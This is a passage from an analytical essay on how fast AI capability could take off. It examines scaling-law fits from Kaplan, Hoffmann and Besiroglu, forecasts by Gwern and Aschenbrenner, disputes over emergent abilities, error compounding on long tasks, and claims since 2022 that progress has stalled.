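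Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered him with a version of Christiano's argument. He argued that someone will have a partial version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Researchers would combine it with language models and let it imitate human data, even if brains don't learn that way, and its gains would become part of the existing trend. He also expects the first versions to be inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. So well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a huge cluster would have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. Greenblatt also does not think that a simple core implies a short path. Much of how modern language models work could be explained in about 30 pages, but developers needed years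 to get from the basic idea to current systems.

He also questions the example of AlphaZero. He estimates that in Go, a tenfold increase in computation improved a program by two to four standard deviations of human playing strength. Going from a skilled player to one far above the world champion would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For future AI near the level of top human experts, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation, which is hard to fit into a few extra weeks of training.

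Byrnes was not persuaded. He thinks imitation would hold a brain-like learner back, because a person who automatically repeated what others said would understand less. He also says that AI researchers already know about the parts of the brain's method that could be added to language models. For takeoff to be gradual, he argues, something must keep a promising system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work while leaving it promising, and he cannot think what that would be. Greenblatt suggests that the limit would be how efficiently the system uses computation.

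Another participant argued that evolution must have built the brain through steps that were each useful, so the method should come in useful pieces. This does not quite follow, because someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the original gradually.

Neither man can point to a working example of the new paradigm. Greenblatt has the stronger case on precedent, since very profitable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long and then work almost perfectly at once. Byrnes concedes this but cites exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. His best evidence is the brain, which shows that a far more efficient way of learning exists, but not how many steps away it is. He also expected language models to remain research tools in the same class as search engines and programming libraries. That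 view is harder to defend now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. His argument would still hold if language models stalled completely, since it never relied on them.

Greenblatt expects a takeoff that is still fast in the everyday sense, lasting from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. He does not assume that language models will bring it about unaided. The two disagree more about whether there would be a jump, and how much anyone would foresee, than about whether the world would change quickly.

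## What scaling laws say, and the argument from them against a plateau

One route to rapid takeoff is to keep scaling up language models, which does not depend on an undiscovered idea. These models have become better at predicting text as developers made them larger, and the improvement has been regular enough to forecast. Proponents argue that a trend with such a long record is unlikely to stop just before AI can do AI research.

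### How researchers fit a scaling law

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so researchers experiment on small ones. They train dozens or hundreds of models of various sizes on various amounts of text and record each final loss. They choose a formula with a few unknown constants and find the values that best match the recorded losses. They then use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger model from its size and amount of training data.

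The formula usually contains a power law, in which multiplying the input by ten divides the output by a fixed number, however large the input already is. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where each step is a tenfold increase, a power law is a straight line, and researchers forecast by extending the line.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that this works for language models. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and their law for compute held across eight orders of magnitude. When researchers split the compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%. The design of the network mattered little. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one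 with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly to make models larger. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and for two years most of the biggest models were trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, whatever their size.

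Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 arithmetic operations, and varied model size within each. On a given budget, a very small model gets plenty of text but has too few parameters to make use of it, and a very large one gets too little text. The best size lay in between and grew in proportion to the best amount of text, so with ten times the compute, parameters and tokens should each roughly triple. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of one training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

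Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result on the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters. That budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine in their experiment. Their fits implied that 40 to 70 billion parameters would be better for it, so they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a standard test collection, and it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The extrapolation succeeded far outside the fitted range, although the researchers point out that they had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

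### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6ND operations, or six per parameter for each token.

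The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size term is

406.4 / (7×10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

and the data term is

410.7 / (1.4×10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. (These figures use natural logarithms, so each unit equals 1.44 bits.) Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten takes about 100 times the compute. The size term drops to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, which brings the loss to about 1.81. The part above the 1.69 floor halves, from 0.25 to 0.12, but the total loss falls by only 6%. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, falls from 6.9 to 6.1, and its floor is 5.4.

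The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, lacked the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's graphs. The published formula fitted these results badly. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the software searching for the constants had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data term by about 13%. The reported margins of error were narrow enough to require some 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

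| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times as much of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Distance above the floor, before and after | 0.25, then 0.12 | 0.16, then 0.07 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the new one leaves over a third less room for improvement beneath it. Nobody has measured the floor directly. It is inferred by fitting the curve, so anyone who uses a scaling law to argue that a lot of loss remains to be removed is relying on one of its least secure numbers. The correction does support how Hoffmann and colleagues allocated compute. Their published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the results of their other methods, while the new constants imply the 20 they actually used.

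### Three arguments from the curve

Gwern made the early case against a plateau in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-3 had just appeared with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to start fading at around 100 billion parameters. They had not, so he inferred that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful to build. He thought the field was not yet halfway, as measured by loss.

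His larger claim, the scaling hypothesis, is that intelligence results from applying simple learning methods to varied experience at sufficient scale. He supported it by arguing that better prediction should require better thinking. For example, a network can memorize some sums, but the internet contains far too many to memorize them all, so beyond a certain point the most compact way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic.

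In a May 2022 follow-up, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent". He was right that models would keep improving as they got larger, which many researchers then thought absurd. But he overemphasized parameter count, since Hoffmann and colleagues showed that models like GPT-3 were already too large for the amount of text they were trained on. He also wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race.

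OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more exacting test. The company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, researchers used the fit to predict the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI concluded only that developers can forecast some aspects of a large model before training it, and warned that certain abilities remain hard to predict.

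The forecast covered a much larger gap than the Chinchilla test. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. One published success also gives little idea of how often such forecasts fail, because companies have no particular reason to publish failures.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further and gave dates. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he counted orders of magnitude of effective compute. GPT-4 had used about 3,000 to 10,000 times as much physical compute as GPT-2, and he credited better algorithms with another factor of 10 to 100. In four years, this had turned a model he compared to a preschooler into one he compared to a smart high-school student. He expected compute and algorithmic efficiency each to keep growing by about half an order of magnitude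 (roughly threefold) a year, producing another jump of the same size by the end of 2027. He also expected gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and training them to work as agents. He thought it strikingly plausible that models could then do the work of an AI researcher.

At half an order of magnitude a year each, compute and algorithms would together give 10,000-fold growth in four years, but Aschenbrenner forecasts about 100,000-fold. His ranges for compute and for algorithms each run up to three orders of magnitude, and his forecast needs a total of five, so at least one of them has to exceed the roughly two that its trend gives. As Dubach observes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the factors multiply, so errors in them multiply too. If each grew by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, the gain over four years would be about 630-fold.

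Effective compute also does not translate directly into ability. In Hoffmann's formula, each equal multiple of compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so the scaling law does not imply that the next 100,000-fold increase will improve ability as much as the last. Aschenbrenner relies on a separate pattern, in which equal multiples have brought roughly equal gains in ability. His main evidence is a comparison of three generations of models with schoolchildren of different ages. Kaplan and colleagues suggest one reason the pattern might continue. If much of the loss is unavoidable, the distance from that floor is a better measure of quality than the loss itself, and a small reduction near the floor could be a large improvement.

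Aschenbrenner's forecast has until the end of 2027 to come true. So far it has held up better than the claim, common when he wrote, that progress had stalled. Epoch's capability index has kept climbing, and AI now does most of the coding at AI companies, though coding is only part of a researcher's job. Some of this progress came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining scaling laws do not cover, so it is better evidence for his overall forecast than for extrapolating from the loss curve. He accepted that a shortage of text could cause a plateau unless companies found new methods.

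### How far a fit can reach

A scaling law describes past experiments, and no accepted theory explains why it holds. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that, without a theory, it was hard to tell when to trust their laws. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law? (2025)* still calls the reason for the power law unclear.

Kaplan's laws were certain to fail somewhere. They set no minimum loss, so with enough compute the predicted loss goes to zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew was impossible. The team also found that two of the laws would contradict each other at about 8.6×10^23 operations, where the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with the recommended amount of text. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance near that point, although their estimate of it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.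 By the estimates Aschenbrenner uses, training GPT-4 took roughly 9 to 46 times that much compute, and its loss still matched OpenAI's forecast.

The contradiction came mainly from the advice to add text slowly. In Kaplan's fits, the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of text, D, is proportional to D^−0.095. If D grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, that limit falls as compute to the power −0.048, nearly the same rate as the loss itself. Someone who had taken Kaplan's conjecture as a forecast of a plateau would have been misled by a correctable error in how developers trained models.

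The choice of formula makes a large difference outside the tested range. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum (2026)* surveys published results and reports that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a power law with no floor. The Chinchilla formula has a floor, and its exponent for the loss above that floor is about 0.154. Both formulas can describe small experiments well. But starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 1.81 under the Chinchilla formula and to 1.54 under the power law with no floor. A loss of 1.54 is below the Chinchilla formula's floor.

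*Skaling (2026)* measures how well scaling formulas extrapolate by fitting them to some training runs and checking them against others. In one collection of runs, Hoffmann's formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When the formula was fitted to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the errors far outside the range quadrupled. A rival formula, which combines model size and data more as Kaplan's does, was only slightly more accurate at long range in the first case but had about a sixth of the error in the second. *Ambiguous Fits (2026)* treats this as an instance of the Rashomon effect, in which many different statistical models fit the same data about equally well. It also cites the Delphi project, whose scaling laws extrapolate 300 times past the fitted range.

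These disagreements are mostly about how fast the loss falls, not whether it falls, but they get worse at the scales that matter for takeoff. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve where they had assumed a straight line, so fits to the smallest third of their results gave different predictions from fits to the largest third. Outsiders can't easily check whether any of the published fits holds for the biggest models of 2026, because the leading companies publish little about their models' size, compute or loss.

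### Diminishing returns in money

With an exponent of 0.154, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. If a training run costs $100 million, then at constant prices and with the same methods, the next halving would cost $9 billion and the one after that about $800 billion. Using Hoffmann's constants and starting from Chinchilla, the first halving would lower the loss by about 0.12 and the second by 0.06. The line on the graph stays straight only because each step along the horizontal axis represents ten times as much spending.

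Falling chip prices and better algorithms make this less daunting. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner's rates imply, the loss above the floor shrinks by 30% a year and halves about every two years. If effective compute grows only threefold a year, halving takes about four years. There is no plateau in either case, although the absolute gains get smaller. If developers added only a fixed amount of effective compute each year, every doubling would take twice as long as the last and reduce the remaining loss by 10%. Eventually, few people would notice any progress. The claim that scaling will continue therefore depends largely on exponential growth in the inputs.

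### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people who extrapolate scaling laws misunderstand what the laws measure. They accept that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has improved with striking regularity. But users care about what a model can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that no comparable law governs the appearance of new abilities. If models can only learn tasks that their training text contains, more text will eventually stop helping. They add that trends can end without warning, as when processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and aircraft speeds in the 1970s. Language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, they wrote, or might have none.

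They are right that falling loss does not guarantee new abilities, so the argument from scaling needs a separate premise for that step. Still, loss is a more useful guide than their argument suggests. Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as Gopher, predicted text better and also scored higher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower in only four. An earlier sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That prediction is hard to reconcile with models' later progress in programming.

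The comparison with processors and aircraft also supports a narrower conclusion than a general warning about trends, namely that progress in speed ended when people stopped paying for it. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, chip makers gave up on clock speed because further increases cost too much and did little for overall performance, and airlines came to prefer fuel efficiency. The equivalent for AI would be companies deciding to stop scaling. Narayanan and Kapoor call that a business decision, and so far companies have chosen to keep spending.

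Trend lines have misled pessimists too. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, the best models solved about 5% of it. The researchers judged from the trend that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Aschenbrenner recounts that the best score reached 50% within about a year and later passed 90%. Some of the methods had changed by then, so this does not show that size alone was enough, but it does show that a curve fitted to one set of methods can be a poor guide to how the next will perform.

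### What the law rules out

Within the range researchers have tested, the scaling law makes it very unlikely that loss will suddenly stop improving while the inputs keep growing. If a developer trained a model with ten times the parameters on ten times as much text of similar quality and the loss didn't improve, they would first suspect a fault in the training run. The law is therefore evidence against the view that pretraining will plateau for no particular reason.

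It is much weaker evidence against a plateau in general. The formula predicts a plateau if either input stops growing. With Hoffmann's constants, even an infinitely large model would not get below a loss of about 1.85 on 1.4 trillion tokens. The law also doesn't specify what loss a model would need to do AI research. The required loss might be 1.80, which is achievable with Hoffmann's constants but below the minimum implied by those of Besiroglu and colleagues. Or no amount of text prediction might be enough without other training.

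The same regularity is also evidence against a jump. Each additional unit of compute improves a model on the curve slightly less than the last. Nothing in the formula makes progress accelerate, so any acceleration would have to come from automated research.

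## Whether lower loss brings new abilities

The scaling argument for rapid takeoff works only if lower loss brings new abilities, above all the ability to do AI research. Its proponents usually point out that past reductions in loss brought new abilities. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether those abilities appear gradually or in jumps, and whether anyone could have predicted them from smaller models.

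### Abilities that small models lacked

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability, because those scores show no trend.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes many of its examples from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. One of these tests covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it, but the 13-billion-parameter model did far better. Google's LaMDA models also improved sharply, but only at 68 billion parameters and with about five times as much compute as GPT-3 had needed. On the MMLU exam questions, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while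 models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

These thresholds depend on more than model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, though the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

A score that stays flat as models grow can be a misleading guide to what larger models of the same type can do. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at full size. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google then trained a PaLM model of the same general type as GPT-3 with about eight times the compute, and it beat chance.

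Wei and colleagues also checked whether the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, they measured the loss on the correct answers instead. The loss improved steadily even among the smaller models, whose scores had looked random. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, it improved on right and wrong answers alike, and the two separated only at the scale where accuracy rose, so the early gains in loss had not made the models better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On three tasks that required written answers, the jump remained even when the scoring gave partial credit.

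### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute apparent sudden jumps in ability mostly to how answers are scored. Researchers often mark an answer right only if every part of it is right. Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰. When p is 50%, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions. At 80% the success rate is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. As p rises from 90% to 99%, the average number of correct steps rises only from 9 to 9.9, but the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

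They tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to produce correct four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or change to correct each one. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got whole sums right more often than chance.

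For LaMDA, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published outputs. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice score gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and nothing otherwise. When they replaced it with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. Across BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures, the multiple-choice score and one that required an exact match with the expected text. The team also created a jump where nobody had reported one, by setting a pass mark for how accurately a small network had to reproduce an image.

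Some jumps remained even when answers were given partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that at least one partial-credit measure, which compares the longest sequences of words that two texts share, falls sharply when the error rate rises slightly. That weakens the evidence from written answers, but it doesn't explain why right and wrong answers separated so late on the multiple-choice tasks.

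The objection explains many of the early graphs well. But the jumps are still real for people who use the models, since an accountant has no use for a total with only nine of its ten digits correct. Schaeffer and colleagues also say explicitly that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

Newer experiments have found jumps that scoring cannot explain. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs at each size, each with different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated string of text. The researchers tracked the probability each model gave the correct token, which is used to calculate the loss.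 This probability stayed very small for a long stretch of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

When a model made the leap depended partly on chance. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the task, while all twenty runs at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns from just after the leap into the model from just before it, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance.

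These models are tiny by current standards, and their abilities jumped during training, not from one model size to the next. Text contains so many patterns that the total loss could fall smoothly while a model learned each pattern abruptly. The chance that a model has a given skill also seems to rise gradually with size. But a company that trains its largest model only once could not tell from an average over ten runs which skills that model will have.

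### How small gains add up over long tasks

The arithmetic that makes ten-step tasks hard also makes small improvements valuable on long ones. Instead of fixing the number of steps, we can fix the success rate at one half and calculate how long a task the model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length H satisfies p^H = 1/2, so

H = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Steps in a task completed half the time |
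|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 6,931 |

Scores on the ten-step test barely improve after the second row, but the length of task within reach keeps growing tenfold. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula and argue that short tests understate the benefit of continued scaling. If an AI system's economic value depends on how long a task it can finish, companies may have good reason to keep paying for gains that look tiny.

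Those gains still take a lot of compute. To double the length of its tasks, a model has to halve its error rate. If errors fell only as fast as the reducible part of the loss in Hoffmann's formula, each doubling would take about 90 times as much compute. METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, had found a doubling every seven months. Unless effective compute was growing about 90-fold every seven months, models must have reduced their errors on these tasks faster than the loss fell, or become better at recovering from them.

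The length of task a model can complete also depends heavily on the success rate the user needs. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step completes a 693-step task half the time, but for a 99% success rate, the longest task it can manage is ten steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the result. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

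The researchers tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer directly, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have lasted 69 turns. Larger models lasted clearly more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

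Accuracy fell as the task went on. To test whether the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes caused this, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers, making all of them correct in some trials and inserting errors in others. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as more errors were inserted, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This may happen because the model is trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

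In models with over 200 billion parameters, length alone hardly reduced accuracy, but the models' own earlier errors still did. Reasoning solved this problem for Qwen3 models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to work through each turn before answering. When they did so, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could add no more than six without writing out intermediate steps. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

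The largest improvements in these experiments came from reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure. A few lines of ordinary code would also do the task perfectly. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

Some mistakes in research are harder to notice than mistakes in addition, and others are easier. A bad choice of experiment may go unnoticed for weeks, but a programmer knows at once that something is wrong when a program crashes. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage. Its effective accuracy is then 99.9%, and it can complete tasks ten times as long as it could without the repairs, even though it is no better at any single step.

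### Predicting abilities in advance

Developers would like to forecast scores on useful tasks the way they forecast loss. A common method is to first predict a large model's loss from its compute, then predict its score from that loss using a curve fitted to smaller models.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the second stage in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, using 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss fell, others changed direction or showed no clear trend, and a few rose abruptly in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

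Researchers could not forecast the score with a simple curve on 61% of the tasks. This does not mean scaling failed on all of them, because a score that suddenly shoots up counts as irregular here even though it is an improvement.

The curves also depend on choices that seem unimportant. For example, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. A test of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in several other ways. A third test seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from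 two existing projects and expect that better methods could overcome some of these problems.

Loss predicts a model's abilities much better when developers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss had matching abilities, even when they differed in scale and architecture. In practice, companies keep changing their data. They also train their models further after pretraining, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can change scores substantially with no extra pretraining compute. Part of the difficulty may be that the average loss reduces a model to one number. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) treats that number as too crude to predict every task, and instead feeds the loss on individual tokens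 into a neural network that forecasts the scores.

The most promising recent method deals directly with scores near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make a test easier by giving models progressively larger hints. They might show the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first fifth, and so on, or show the whole solution with some of the words blanked out. With hints, small models that fail the original test start to get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get larger. A bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model, so the researchers can fit one formula to both model size and hint size, and use it to predict how a large model will do with no hint.

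The researchers tested forecasting with hints on the Delphi project's series of models, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 10²² operations. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the researchers forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of its actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several families of models and three tests, using hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

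This is good evidence that at least some emergent abilities are predictable with the right measurement. It fits Schaeffer and colleagues' view that models often improve steadily while their scores stay flat. But the method works only if someone has already solved the problem or a stronger model can help with the answer. Researchers could apply it to past discoveries in machine learning, where they know which experiments worked, but they could not write hints for a research problem that nobody has solved.

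### From abilities to takeoff

This gives some support to people who expect AI to have sudden effects. If a research job has 100 steps and every step has to go right, a model with 95% accuracy per step would finish it 0.6% of the time, one with 99% accuracy 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy 90% of the time. A manager who tried each model as it appeared would see a useless system become dependable within two releases, even if nothing unusual happened to the loss.

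The change would be less sudden for a company that already had people checking the model's work. They would fix five steps per 100 at 95% accuracy, one per 100 at 99%, and one per 1,000 at 99.9%. Their productivity would improve well before the model could work alone, and anyone who counted the corrections would see full automation coming. The jump in usefulness is largest when the model has to complete an entire task unattended. Whether smooth improvement in models could produce a sudden takeoff therefore depends partly on how much people and models can usefully share the work of AI research.

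The same evidence weakens any claim that scaling laws guarantee a particular ability. Forecasters have succeeded on tests with known answers, but even there an ordinary curve often fails to predict performance. Nobody has a comparable curve for choosing a worthwhile experiment or recognizing that a surprising result is a mistake. Wei and colleagues warn that some abilities may never emerge, especially on tasks very unlike the training data, and that others may emerge but level off below the standard people need.

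The better argument for the second premise of the scaling route is the record of past models. Larger and better-trained models kept acquiring skills that earlier ones lacked, including some that researchers had thought would need a different design. It is therefore reasonable to expect more new skills, which may well include the ability to do research. But this is an ordinary inference from past experience, without the precision of the loss curve.

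## Claims that progress has stalled, and the record since

Inferences from past models are only as reliable as the record of progress behind them, and people have claimed several times since 2022 that this progress has ended. Some meant that pretraining had stopped producing gains, and others meant that AI as a whole had stopped improving. Many articles treated these as the same claim, but AI can keep improving even if the gains from pretraining stop.

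### Marcus's wall

The best-known claim appeared in Nautilus in March 2022. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and suggested that the field was perhaps already approaching diminishing returns. He cited research from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but improved much less in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

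Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which uses explicit rules that work on any input, as algebra does. He pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

Within weeks of the essay, DeepMind published Chinchilla and Google published PaLM, and GPT-4 followed a year later. Reasoning, one of the weaknesses Marcus listed, became the area of fastest improvement. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to AGI. Progress short of AGI cannot refute that argument, but the essay was wrong to suggest that limits were already close. His case for hybrids is harder to judge, because today's models write and run ordinary computer code, which is a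 kind of symbol manipulation, but a large neural network still determines what code to write.

### The pretraining reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that new training runs at leading AI companies had fallen short of the companies' hopes. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At a machine learning conference that December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing but the supply of training data from the internet was not.

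Sutskever was talking about one stage of training, and he expected other methods to take over. In the same talk he discussed superintelligence as something that would arrive, which much of the commentary left out.

Reasoning models were already becoming the standard. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 the best systems answered about 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from over 100 fields, up from about 5% in January. Most of the year's improvements did not come from larger training runs. They concluded that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau, since cleverer techniques probably remained undiscovered. That seems a fair reading of one good year, though the success of a single new technique is little evidence of how many more there are.

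### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, widely taken to be Orion, in February 2025. It was the company's largest model and cost developers many times as much as OpenAI's usual one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it would not crush benchmarks, and the company removed it from its API that summer. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and smaller models trained to reason beat it at mathematics and programming. It was decent evidence that pretraining alone had become poor value for money, but not that AI progress had halted.

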